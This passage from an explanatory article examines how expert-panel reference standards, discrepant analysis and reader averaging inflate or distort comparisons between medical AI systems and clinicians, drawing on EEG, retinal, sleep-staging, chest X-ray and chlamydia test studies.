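The advantage shrinks as the panel grows, because each vote matters less. With five such readers, a member agrees with the majority in 81.4% of cases and an equally accurate outsider in 76.5%. An AI system therefore needs about 86% accuracy to tie with a member. With seven readers, it needs about 83%.

### Three remedies and their costs

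Researchers can remove this advantage by scoring each reader against a consensus formed without that reader, a method called leave-one-reader-out. They can also divide the clinicians into a panel that sets the reference standard and a separate group that they compare with the AI system. Or they can do without a consensus and score everyone against each individual reader in turn. Here is how each method works out for readers who are 80% accurate and make independent errors:

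| Scoring method | Cases kept | Reader, 80% accurate | AI, 80% accurate | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three, including the reader | 100% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 89.6% |
| Leave-one-reader-out from a group of three, disputed cases dropped | 68% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| Separate panel of three | 100% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 89.6% |
| Pairwise, against each single reader | 100% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |

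All three remedies give a reader and an equally accurate AI system the same score, but each has a drawback. Leaving one reader out of an odd-numbered panel makes the number of votes even, so they can tie. Researchers then have to drop the tied cases, count them as negative or let one reader decide. The smaller panel is also less accurate. Four of these readers with a tie-break would be right in 89.6% of cases, no better than three, compared with 94.2% for all five.

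Separate panels of three or five cannot tie on a yes/no question, but they need more clinicians, and the result depends on which clinicians are assigned to which panel. Pairwise scoring uses every case and needs no tie-break. However, its standard is a single reader, which is less accurate than a panel, so the perfect system's lead over the readers is 12 points instead of 16.

### Status epilepticus and the deciding vote

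Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, compared scores with and without each reader's own vote in the consensus. Electrographic status epilepticus is prolonged seizure activity on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical signals, and needs urgent treatment. The AI system looks for seizure activity that lasts ten continuous minutes or fills a fifth of any hour. Five experts read all 604 recordings, and two more read 382 of them. No reader had clinical information about the patients.

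The majority found status epilepticus in only eight recordings. The number of cases that each reviewer and the AI found follows from the published percentages:

| Reviewer | Found, own vote included | Found, own vote removed | AI, same reduced panel | Specificity, reviewer | Specificity, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 98.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 100% | 94.0% |
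| 3 (382 recordings) | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 98.7% | 92.3% |
| 4 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 98.8% | 93.6% |
| 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| 7 (382 recordings) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 98.9% | 92.1% |

The reviewers' median sensitivity falls from 75% to 60% when each reviewer's own vote is removed from the consensus used to score them. The AI's sensitivity is 87.5% against the full panel, and its median sensitivity against the reduced panels is 100%. Its median specificity against the reduced panels is 93.5%, compared with 98.7% for the reviewers.

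Part of the reviewers' drop in performance comes from how the study handled ties. A recording counted as positive only if more than half of the reviewers called it positive, so a tie counted as negative. Suppose five reviewers split 3 to 2 in favor of status epilepticus. If one of the three is left out, the vote is 2 to 2, the recording becomes negative, and that reviewer's detection counts as a false alarm. If one of the two is left out, the vote is 3 to 1, and that reviewer has missed a case. All five reviewers are therefore scored as wrong on this recording, while the AI is scored as correct against some of the reduced panels whichever answer it gives.

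Five of the eight positive recordings depended on a single vote. Reviewer 4 had called all eight positive, and only three stayed positive without that vote. The AI found all three clearer cases, and five of the seven reviewers also found every clearer case they read. The AI missed one of the eight recordings. Leaving out any of the four reviewers who had called that recording positive produced a tie, which turned the AI's miss into a correct answer.

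Alsherbini and colleagues also formed every possible panel of three from the five reviewers who had read every recording, which avoids ties. Depending on which three reviewers voted, between 4 and 18 recordings counted as status epilepticus, with a median of 10. Against these panels, the AI had a median sensitivity of 71.4%, compared with 50% for the reviewers not on the panel. Median specificity was 93.9% for the AI and 98.4% for the reviewers. The AI's higher sensitivity therefore doesn't depend only on the tie rule.

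It may largely reflect a lower threshold, though. Reviewer 2 called one of the 604 recordings positive, reviewer 4 called about 90, and the AI flagged 43. Flagging more recordings usually catches more of the panel's positives but also raises more false alarms. Reviewer 4 had the same sensitivity as the AI and lower specificity, while every other reviewer beat the AI on at least one of the two measures.

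With so few positive cases, one recording can change a reviewer's sensitivity by 12 to 33 percentage points. The study's p-value below 0.001 for the comparison with panels of three comes from 5,000 resamplings of the same data, which cannot make up for the shortage of cases. Ceribell, which makes both the EEG headset and the AI system, also employs some of the study's authors and owns the expert reviews. Alsherbini and colleagues state that they measured agreement with a majority, not with the patients' true condition.

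### Dropping disputed cases or separating the panels

Another way to handle ties is to exclude disputed cases. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) had three retina specialists read 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye, then scored each specialist against the other two, excluding any image on which those two disagreed. This removed at most 2.3% of images for diabetic retinopathy, but between 6.1% and 11.6% for age-related macular degeneration, whose early signs overlap with normal aging.

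The study simulated a workflow in which software from VUNO, a company that took part in the research, clears images it classifies as normal and sends the rest to a specialist. The simulation doesn't test whether the software is better than a specialist. The software can only remove images from review, so the workflow can't detect cases that the specialist would have missed alone. Mean sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4% for diabetic retinopathy and from 85.7% to 84.5% for macular degeneration.

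The exclusions made the workflow look more efficient. For macular degeneration, the software sent 13.5% to 16.8% of the images the experts agreed on for review, but 19.6% of all images. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may overstate both accuracy and the reduction in work.

Dropping disputed cases also makes it harder to show that AI is better than experts. In the earlier example, where readers are right on 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, two readers disagree on 2% of the easy cases and 48% of the hard ones. Excluding disagreements would therefore remove almost half of the hard cases, where a better system could show its advantage.

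Excluding an expert also doesn't make the remaining consensus neutral. One specialist had a sensitivity of 64.6% for macular degeneration, while the other two had 98.6% and 93.9%. But that specialist also had the highest specificity, at 99.7%, which suggests a stricter definition of the disease. The two more lenient specialists agreed that 854 images were positive, while the pairs that included the stricter one agreed on 560 and 588. The stricter specialist may have missed disease, or the other two may have mistaken normal aging for disease.

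Using separate panels to set the reference standard and to compare with the model keeps the disputed cases and gives every reader the same standard. Six radiologists read the test images for MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays. Three of them, chosen at random, set the reference standard by majority vote, and the study compared the other three with its model. The CheXpert test set that Elangovan and colleagues used also has separate panels.

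With separate panels, researchers can also score the comparison readers' majority vote against the reference panel. A system will probably find the majority vote harder to beat than any single reader. But dividing the same radiologists differently could produce different labels, as different panels of three did in the EEG study, and three comparison readers give little idea of how much radiologists in general vary.

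### Sleep staging

Sleep researchers have unusually good data for these comparisons, because several experts have scored the same recordings. Scorers divide a night into 30-second segments and label each as wakefulness or one of four sleep stages. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (Bakker, Ross and colleagues, 2022) analyzed three datasets, in which all scorers agreed on 46% of segments when there were six scorers and on 32% when there were twelve.

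Vallat and Walker (2021), in *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging*, tested a free program called YASA on recordings that five experts had scored. They compared YASA with the consensus of all five, and each expert with the consensus of the other four. When votes tied, they used the answer of the scorer who agreed most with the others that night. They also tested two existing programs, including one called U-Sleep. These are the median agreement scores:

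| | Healthy adults, 25 nights | Patients with sleep apnea, 50 nights |
|---|---|---|
| YASA | 86.6% | 84.3% |
| U-Sleep | 89.0% | 86.7% |
| Five experts, range | 78.8% to 86.6% | 80.4% to 84.5% |

Vallat and Walker reasonably conclude that YASA matches human scorers, but the programs had a slight advantage because they were scored against a consensus of five experts, which is usually more reliable than the consensus of four used for each human. In the yes/no example, a judge who is 80% accurate scores 76.5% against five independent readers and 73.8% against four with a tie-break, almost three points less. The effect on sleep staging may be smaller or larger, since there are five possible answers and the scorers' errors are not independent. But U-Sleep led the best expert by only 2.4 points in healthy adults and 2.2 in patients, so the difference in panel size might explain its lead. Scoring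 each program against the same four experts as the person it is compared with would remove this advantage.

In *Multi-scored sleep databases*, Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues (2023) used the same two sets of recordings but scored each expert against a consensus that included that expert's own vote. The experts' average agreement was 87.9% for healthy adults and 86.5% for patients. The five medians from Vallat and Walker average 84.9% and 82.7%. The difference of three to four points is about what one would expect from including each expert's own vote, but the studies also summarized the nights differently and did not include exactly the same recordings.

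The results from Fiorillo and colleagues also show how misleading an average reader can be. On a third dataset, with recordings of 70 women, one of their models agreed with the consensus in 81.8% of segments, while the six scorers averaged 68.7%. But three scorers did better than the model, at 83.0%, 87.2% and 89.4%. Two others, at 40.7% and 38.9%, lowered the average.

Those two scores are probably a data error. Bakker and colleagues appear to have used the same recordings, since theirs also came from 70 women aged 40 to 57 and were scored by six people at five sites. In their study, all six scorers agreed on 46% of segments. Each scorer matches the consensus whenever all six agree, so none could have matched it in only 39% of segments. The labels of two scorers may have been misaligned with the recordings in the later study. Whatever the cause, the model's lead over the "average" scorer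 is poor evidence of how it compares with a competent one.

Bakker and colleagues compared each expert scorer with the others. They found that a program from Philips, where most of them worked, agreed with the consensus more than individual scorers did. Cohen's kappa was 0.78 for the program and 0.69 for the scorers in the dataset with six scorers, 0.74 and 0.67 with nine, and 0.75 and 0.67 with twelve.

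Kaneda, Ogaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, found that their models matched the agreement among four human scorers on sleep stages and brief awakenings, but not on breathing events. The scorers had trained for the task by comparing their answers with a lead scorer's and revising some of their own. The recordings used to measure human agreement included 25 of the 27 training recordings for sleep stages and all five for breathing events. This probably made the humans agree more than they would on new recordings, so the comparison may have been unfair to the models. The training also brought the scorers' answers closer to those of the lead scorer, who may have been wrong.

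### CheXNet and the typical opinion

A well-known early claim of superiority relied on pairwise scoring. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. They compared the network with four radiologists on 420 images. Its F1, the measure that Elangovan and colleagues also used, was 0.435. The radiologists averaged 0.387, and Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that the network exceeded the average radiologist. One of the four radiologists scored higher than the network, at 0.442.

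The four radiologists and CheXNet each produced a set of labels. The researchers scored each set against each of the other four and averaged the results. CheXNet's score is therefore its average agreement with the four radiologists, while each radiologist's score is an average over the other three radiologists and CheXNet. This means the system being tested supplied a quarter of the standard used to score each radiologist.

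The published figures are enough to remove CheXNet's labels from the radiologists' average. F1 depends on the number of cases that both judges call positive and the number that only one of them does, so it stays the same if the judge and the reference swap places. The four comparisons of a radiologist with CheXNet therefore average 0.435 in either direction. The radiologists' average covers 16 comparisons, and subtracting these four leaves 12 between radiologists:

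(16 × 0.387 − 4 × 0.435) ÷ 12 = 0.371

Including the model's labels in the standard raised the radiologists' average from about 0.371 to 0.387, so CheXNet's lead would have been larger without them.

The more serious problem is that such a lead need not mean CheXNet was more accurate. It agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with one another, but an opinion near the middle of theirs would do the same even if it were wrong. Suppose three people guess that a room is at 20, 22 and 24 degrees. Their average guess, 22, differs from the individual guesses by 1.3 degrees on average, while the individual guesses differ from one another by 2.7 degrees on average. Those differences would be the same if the room were at 18 degrees, but the person who guessed 20 would then be closer than the average.

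The same thing can happen with diagnoses. In the earlier example of patients X-rayed lying down, the model that has learned the readers' habit is four percentage points less accurate than the readers, yet it agrees with each of them in 96% of cases, while two readers agree with each other in 93.6%.

Systems that learn from many clinicians should be good at predicting a typical opinion. CheXNet learned from the reports on almost 99,000 X-rays, and the Philips program from the work of thirty sleep scorers at eight laboratories. Averaging many opinions can also remove random errors, making a system more accurate, but pairwise scores can't show whether a system has become more accurate or better at imitating the clinicians' shared habits. Alsherbini and colleagues suggest that a system like theirs could model the readers' consensus, which describes what it does more carefully than "better than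 experts".

### How much readers vary

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, raise a different objection to how researchers summarize the performance of human readers. Readers set different thresholds for calling an image positive. A cautious reader calls many images positive and has high sensitivity and low specificity, while a stricter reader has the reverse. Both may be equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones. If so, they lie on the same receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Because the curve bulges outward, averaging the two readers' figures gives a point inside it, which represents worse performance than either reader's.

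For example, one reader might have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and another the reverse. Both measures then average 77.5%. On a standard symmetrical ROC curve through both readers, someone with a threshold halfway between theirs would score about 83% on both measures. An AI system that scored 80% on both would beat the readers' average, even though it would be worse than either reader at telling the sick from the healthy.

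Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted summary curves to the readers' results in several well-known studies. In a 2017 comparison of an AI system with 22 dermatologists on skin cancer, the dermatologists' average point lay inside the AI's curve, which made them look worse than the AI. But the area under their summary curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the AI.

For CheXNet, averaging made little difference, and the main problem was the small number of radiologists. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the 420 images while keeping the same four radiologists. This accounts for variation between images but not between radiologists. The summary curve accounts for both. The area under the radiologists' summary curve was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.83), and CheXNet's area was 0.77. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer call the evidence for a meaningful difference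 "not compelling". Their estimate is rough because they read the radiologists' results off a published graph and had only about 60 cases of pneumonia.

In the retinal study, specificity for macular degeneration was significantly higher with the AI workflow for each of the three specialists, by an average of 1.6 percentage points. But when Park and colleagues allowed for variation among specialists as well as images, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 6.8, so the improvement was convincing for those three specialists but not for specialists in general.

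Better statistics of this kind show whether an AI's lead would hold up with other readers. They don't change the reference standard, so an AI that outperformed a thousand radiologists might only be better at predicting what radiologists say.

### Colleagues who share the same errors

Leave-one-reader-out analysis stops readers from being scored against their own votes, but the reader left out still shares the panel's habits. When readers are 80% accurate and share half of their errors, as in an earlier example, a perfect AI system agrees with the majority of a three-reader panel in 86.9% of cases. A fourth reader outside the panel agrees in 87.6%. The reader scores higher than the perfect system because repeating the panel's mistakes counts as being correct. Using separate panels produces the same result if both groups have the same habits, as radiologists who trained in the same way may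 well have.

These designs therefore best support the claim that a system is better than individual readers at matching their colleagues. Even this claim requires enough cases, enough readers, and the same panel for judging the system and the readers. Such a system can be useful in practice because a single expert usually reads an EEG, and in the study of status epilepticus the patient's diagnosis would have depended heavily on which expert read it. A system that reliably gave the majority's answer would make care more consistent, but it would also repeat the majority's mistakes.

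## Studies that re-examine only the cases where AI and experts disagree

When an AI system disagrees with its expert panel, the panel may be wrong, so researchers may ask experts to re-examine those cases. If the experts conclude, for example, that the system found a fracture the panel missed, the researchers correct the reference standard and rescore the system. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis. It can uncover real mistakes by the panel, and it uses scarce expert time on cases where either the system or the panel must be wrong. But nobody re-examines the cases where the system and the panel agree, although both may be wrong there too.

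Suppose an AI system and a panel judge 1,000 cases and disagree on 60. The researchers toss a coin for each of the 60 instead of consulting experts, and change the panel's label whenever the coin favors the AI.

| | Panel's labels | After the coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 100 |
| False negatives | 20 | 10 |
| False positives | 40 | 20 |
| True negatives | 860 | 870 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90.9% |
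| Specificity | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| Agreement score | 94% | 97% |

The coin has no connection to the patients, yet the AI's sensitivity rises by almost 11 points. The AI's score can't fall, because a review can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If the reviewers uphold the panel every time, the score stays at 94%. Systems that disagree with the panel more often gain more. One that started at 80% would gain ten points from the coin, compared with three here.

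The distortion is even larger when the AI is compared with clinicians. Suppose a clinician outside the panel also agreed with it in 94% of cases, and the clinician's disagreements were unrelated to the AI's. The coin changes 30 of the panel's labels. The clinician had given the panel's original answer in about 28 of those cases, which now count as errors. The clinician's score drops to 91.4% and the AI's rises to 97%, so the AI leads by almost six points when the two had been tied.

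The same bias can arise outside medicine. If the maintainers of a test for AI systems check only the answers marked wrong, they can find correct answers that were marked wrong but not wrong answers that were marked correct.

### A perfect reviewer doesn't remove the bias

The FDA guidance continues its example of 220 patients by adding a second, imperfect test. Here a panel replaces that test, and the last two columns show the patients' actual condition:

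| AI's answer | Panel's answer | Patients | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Present | Absent | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Absent | Present | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Absent | Absent | 171 | 6 | 165 |

A reviewer who is never wrong re-examines the nine disagreements and sides with the AI on eight. After rescoring, the AI's apparent sensitivity is 45 out of 46 (97.8%) and its apparent specificity is 100%. Its true sensitivity is 86.3%, mainly because the AI and the panel both missed six patients whom the reviewer never saw. Measured against the panel's original labels, sensitivity was 90.9%, so a perfect review of the disagreements made the estimate less accurate.

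Specificity, by contrast, moved closer to its true value of 99.4%, rising from 97.2% against the original labels to 100% after rescoring. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) show in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that this ambiguity is general. Errors in the original reference can bias a score in either direction. Discrepant analysis then raises the score, which can make it more or less accurate.

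### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Much of the debate over discrepant analysis concerned studies of chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. Laboratories used to diagnose it by growing the bacteria in a culture. Newer tests amplify the bacteria's genetic material and can detect infections that a culture misses, but a comparison with culture counts every such detection as a false positive.

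Researchers therefore ran a third test on the disputed samples. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (Rönn, Mc Grath-Lone and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual rule, which counted the new test's positive result as a true positive if the third test was also positive and as a false positive otherwise. Critics objected that this rule rechecked the new test's apparent false positives without a similar effort to find infections the new test had missed.

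The statistician Alula Hadgu, the most persistent critic of discrepant analysis, argued in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (1996) that the method overestimates sensitivity and specificity even when the third test is perfect. Lipman and Astles calculated the size of the bias in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) and found that it usually favors the new test.

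Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that comparison with culture was biased too. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, noted that when a new test is more sensitive than the reference, many infected people may be positive on the new test and negative on the reference. According to Hadgu's later summary, the defenders argued that discrepant analysis typically gave a less biased estimate of specificity than comparison with culture did. In the FDA's example, rescoring moves specificity closer to the truth but sensitivity further from it, so both sides could have a point.

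Hadgu disputed the claim about specificity and also raised an objection that didn't depend on the size of the bias. In *Discrepant analysis* (1999), Hadgu argued that a new test should never help to determine who has the disease. Discrepant analysis breaks this rule because which patients are re-examined depends on the new test's result. According to Hadgu's *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (2000), McAdam's commentary for microbiologists, *Discrepant Analysis* (2000), used a hypothetical example to show that the method could markedly inflate a test's results.

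The FDA sided with the critics. It convened four of its advisory panels in February 1998 to discuss how to handle discrepant results. In its final guidance in 2007, it called the method "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of bias and advised companies not to present the revised table. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also report in their 2019 review of methods that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended.

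The practice nevertheless continued. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, researchers used another method to retest the samples on which the tests disagreed, and their own test's measured specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6%. They also repeated their own test on the same samples and got the same results every time. According to the FDA, such repeats give no useful information about performance, because a test that makes a consistent error will make it again.

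Rönn and colleagues reviewed nine studies that combined the results of several tests, often on samples from different parts of the body, to judge whether each patient was infected. Researchers had developed this approach partly to avoid the bias of discrepant analysis, yet six of the nine studies still used discrepant analysis when results conflicted. Most also used results from the type of sample they were evaluating to help decide who was infected.

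### Investigating disagreements with and without rescoring

Researchers can investigate disagreements without changing the score. Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, compared a genetic test for infected joints with bacterial culture on 1,544 samples of joint fluid. The test missed 20 organisms that culture had found. The study's summary table also lists 79 findings, including four involving antibiotic resistance genes, that the test reported and the comparison methods did not.

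Further testing supported the new test on 76 of those 79 extra findings and supported culture on 14 of the 20 misses. Esteban and colleagues published these results separately and left the test's sensitivity at 90.5%. Rescoring the test with these results would have raised its sensitivity to about 94%, but would not have revealed any organism that both culture and the new test missed.

Even the 76 confirmations are weaker evidence than they appear, because most came from other tests that also amplify DNA, so contamination in a sample could have caused false positives in both. The manufacturer, bioMérieux, also employed several of the study's authors. Still, culture probably missed many organisms, which is useful for a doctor to know when a culture comes back negative.

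Pryce, Haygarth and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, compared two tests for respiratory viruses on 2,000 swabs and used the disagreements to build a new standard. For the four most clinically important viruses, the tests disagreed in 64 of 8,000 comparisons, and a third test resolved those 64. The researchers then scored both original tests against the majority result.

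The third test agreed with the new test 30 times and with the older one 34 times, which is close to an even split. Even so, the share of positives that the new test detected for these viruses rose from 92.0% when the older test defined them to 97.7% under the majority rule. Deciding the disagreements by coin toss would have raised it to about 96%.

Each test's overall agreement with the majority was 99.6%, while the two tests' overall agreement with each other was 99.2%. Some increase was inevitable, because each test's own result counted toward the majority and the third test was not run where the two agreed, which was on 7,936 results. Pryce and colleagues also published the original comparison, so readers can see how much adding the third test changed the figures.

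They also checked 14 samples in which only the new test had found influenza A. All 14 counted as negative under the majority rule, but the material the new test had amplified from each matched the influenza virus. The amounts were tiny, and only one sample tested positive again when rerun. The new test might have picked up low-level infections or traces of contamination, and a vote among three tests couldn't distinguish between the two.

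### When the reviewers are experts

For AI systems that read images, there is often no third laboratory test to settle disputes, so the reviewers are more experts, who may share the panel's habits. In the earlier example of hearts that look bigger when the patient is lying down, an AI system that judged them correctly would contradict the panel. Reviewers who discount the enlargement as much as the panel did would uphold the panel's mistake. Re-examination by experts is therefore better at finding slips than habitual errors. The radiologists in the study by Duggan and colleagues readily accepted subtle fractures once someone pointed them out, but remained divided over where mild edema begins.

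Reviewers can also lean toward the AI. If they see its answer, they may accept it when they would not have reached it themselves. Even if the AI's answer is hidden, they can work it out on a yes/no question if they see the panel's answer and know that every case is a disagreement. If they see neither answer, knowing that every case is disputed may still make them look harder for faint signs of disease than the panel did.

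Including cases on which the AI and the panel agreed makes blinding possible and provides a baseline. The skin lesion study by Cino and colleagues had such a baseline because the dermatologists also read control images that every network had classified correctly.

The dermatologists' agreement with the dataset's labels was close to chance on the images that every network had misclassified. Their kappa was 0.61 on the control images, where the networks and the labels agreed, so the low agreement is unlikely to reflect a general tendency to disagree with the labels. But 0.61 is also well below 1, which means that the dermatologists disagreed with the labels on some control images. Either the dermatologists or the labels were wrong on those images, and a review limited to disagreements between the networks and the labels would have missed these errors.

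### Reviewing a sample of the agreed cases

Reviewing every agreed case would remove the bias, but it would usually be too expensive. Hawkins and colleagues, two of whom worked for the diagnostics company Becton Dickinson, developed the statistics for a cheaper design that they credit to Meier (1998). Reviewers examine the disagreements and a random sample of the agreed cases. Each sampled case counts for all the agreed cases it represents, so if reviewers examine one in five, each counts five times.

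In the example with 1,000 cases, blinded reviewers might examine all 60 disagreements, half of the cases that both the AI and the panel called positive, and a fifth of those that both called negative. They would read 272 cases in random order. Suppose they gave these answers:

| AI's answer | Panel's answer | Cases | Reviewed | Reviewers answer "present" | Weight | Estimated total present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
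| Present | Present | 80 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 76 |
| Present | Absent | 40 | 40 | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| Absent | Present | 20 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Absent | Absent | 860 | 172 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

An estimated 132 patients have the condition, and the AI flagged 76 + 28 = 104 of them. If the reviewers are right, the results are:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI, against the panel's labels | 80.0% | 95.6% |
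| AI, after rescoring only the disagreements | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| AI, with the weighted sample | 78.8% | 98.2% |
| Panel, with the weighted sample | 63.6% | 98.2% |

Rescoring only the disagreements makes the AI appear to miss 7% of patients with the condition, when it actually misses about 21%. Its corrected sensitivity is slightly below the original figure, and the panel did considerably worse.

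The estimate of 20 patients whom both missed is based on only four cases. The 95% confidence interval for four in 172 is about 1% to 6%, or between 8 and 50 of the 860 patients. The AI's sensitivity could therefore be from about 64% to 87%, even before allowing for chance in the other groups. When a condition is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from this large group of agreed negatives, so researchers should have reviewers spend much of their time on it.

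Hawkins and colleagues use an invented study of 3,000 samples to illustrate how a perfect third test could be run fewer times. The new test's sensitivity is 90% when measured against an imperfect reference. Running the third test on 200 samples from each of the four combinations of results from the new test and the reference gives an estimate of 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. This takes 800 runs of the third test, whereas a direct comparison of the same precision would need about 1,450. Rescoring only the disagreements would have given 98.6%, which is too high but, in this case, closer to the truth than the original 90%.

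Researchers who only want to compare the AI with the panel can leave out the cases that both called negative. Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001), in *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia*, used relative measures because earlier studies had confirmed results only for people who were positive on the DNA test and negative in culture. In the example, the AI found 104 patients with the condition and the panel found 84. Patients whom both missed lower the two sensitivities in the same proportion, so the AI's sensitivity is 24% higher than the panel's regardless of how many patients both missed. Reviewers can establish this by examining only the 140 cases that the AI or the panel flagged.

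The FDA considers it necessary to re-examine a sample of the cases where AI and experts agree to get unbiased estimates, and requires the reviewer to be a reference standard. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, however, call for further research into whether such designs remove enough of the bias. If the reviewers are a second panel of clinicians, weighting corrects for how the cases were chosen but not for the reviewers' mistakes, so the results still measure agreement with a panel.

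### What the disagreements show on their own

A review of disagreements can still show that the panel made particular errors that the AI did not. If a CT scan reveals a tumor the panel overlooked, the panel was wrong about that case, whatever happened in the others. A hospital could use such cases to learn what kinds of tumor its radiologists miss.

If the reviewers are reliable, disagreements can also show whether the AI or the panel is more accurate, because on a yes/no question the more accurate one is whichever is right in more of the disagreements. In the FDA's example, the AI was right in eight disagreements and wrong in one, so it was right about seven more patients than the panel. In the example with 1,000 cases, it was right in 40 and wrong in 20, so its accuracy was two percentage points higher (95.6% against 93.6%). If the AI and the panel were equally likely to be right in each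 disagreement, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur less than 2% of the time. Discrepant analysis can therefore correctly rank an AI above its panel while greatly overstating the AI's sensitivity.

However, the ranking depends entirely on the reviewers. The result would also be 40 to 20 if the panel had been right in 40 of the disagreements and seeing the AI's answer had led the reviewers to switch to it in half of those.

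## Studies that score both the AI and the experts against outside truth

Reviewers can only settle disagreements between an AI system and a panel as well as they can read the images. Researchers can avoid relying on reviewers by checking every case against outside truth, which is evidence of the patient's condition that doesn't come from the panel's reading, such as a tissue sample, another kind of measurement or a later diagnosis. They score both the AI's answer and the panel's combined answer against that evidence on the same cases. If both miss a tumor, both are marked wrong, so the AI gains nothing by sharing the panel's errors. Such a study can show that the AI is better than the panel's combined answer, but only for the condition that the outside evidence measures.

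### Five expert standards against proven lung cancer

Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, collected 100 chest radiographs in Korea. Fifty came from patients with lung cancer that pathology had confirmed, and 50 from people with normal CT scans. Ten chest radiologists read the images separately, without clinical information, and the researchers turned their readings into five reference standards. Another ten radiologists then read the images alone and, a month later, with a commercial AI system. Measured against pathology and CT, the results were:

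| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 82.6% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Latent class model of all ten experts | 72.6% | 100% | 86.3% |
| Majority vote of seven experts | 68.8% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Most experienced expert | 70.2% | 94.2% | 82.1% |
| Two experts, after discussion | 62.2% | 100% | 81.1% |
| Three experts, after discussion | 60.4% | 98.2% | 79.2% |
| Ten other radiologists, average | 66.4% | 94.2% | 80.3% |
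| The same ten, with AI | 72.8% | 97.7% | 84.9% |

Every expert standard missed more than a quarter of the 50 cancers. Eight of the cancers were not visible on the radiograph, which explains many of the misses but not all. Averaged over many possible panels, the majority's sensitivity rose only from 65.3% with three experts to 68.0% with nine, as would be expected if radiologists tend to miss the same tumors.

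The choice of standard changed everyone's scores. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity:

| Reference standard | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | 66.4%, 94.2% | 72.8%, 97.7% | 82.6%, 100% |
| Most experienced expert | 77.3%, 88.2% | 80.7%, 88.8% | 87.0%, 86.6% |
| Majority of seven | 83.8%, 87.9% | 86.6%, 87.3% | 94.6%, 85.5% |
| Two experts | 84.6%, 84.7% | 88.5%, 85.0% | 97.5%, 83.5% |
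| Three experts | 84.8%, 84.9% | 88.5%, 85.2% | 94.1%, 82.1% |
| Latent class model | 83.2%, 89.6% | 88.3%, 90.8% | 97.4%, 90.0% |

All five expert standards inflated sensitivity, because cancers the experts missed no longer counted as cancers. They also lowered specificity, because anyone who spotted one of those cancers was marked as raising a false alarm. The AI raised no false alarms among the healthy people, so every "false alarm" counted against it under the majority vote was a proven cancer. The AI was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the unaided radiologists when scored against pathology, but only 2.1 points more accurate when scored against the majority vote. The majority vote also hid more than half of the gain in sensitivity that radiologists got from using the AI (2.8 points instead of 6.4).

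The published percentages imply that the AI found about 41 cancers and the panel's majority vote found about 34. The AI found roughly nine that the panel missed and missed two that the panel found. If the two were equally sensitive, a split at least that uneven would happen 6% to 7% of the time, so the result suggests but does not establish that the AI is more sensitive. The study's confidence intervals are much narrower, but they appear to describe the average of 100 resamplings, not the uncertainty from having only 50 patients with cancer.

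The task was also easier than real practice because the controls' scans showed nothing abnormal, so the AI never had to tell a cancer from an old scar. Two of the four researchers had received grants from Lunit, which makes the system, and one held stock options in the company.

### Heart measurements and a question about heart size

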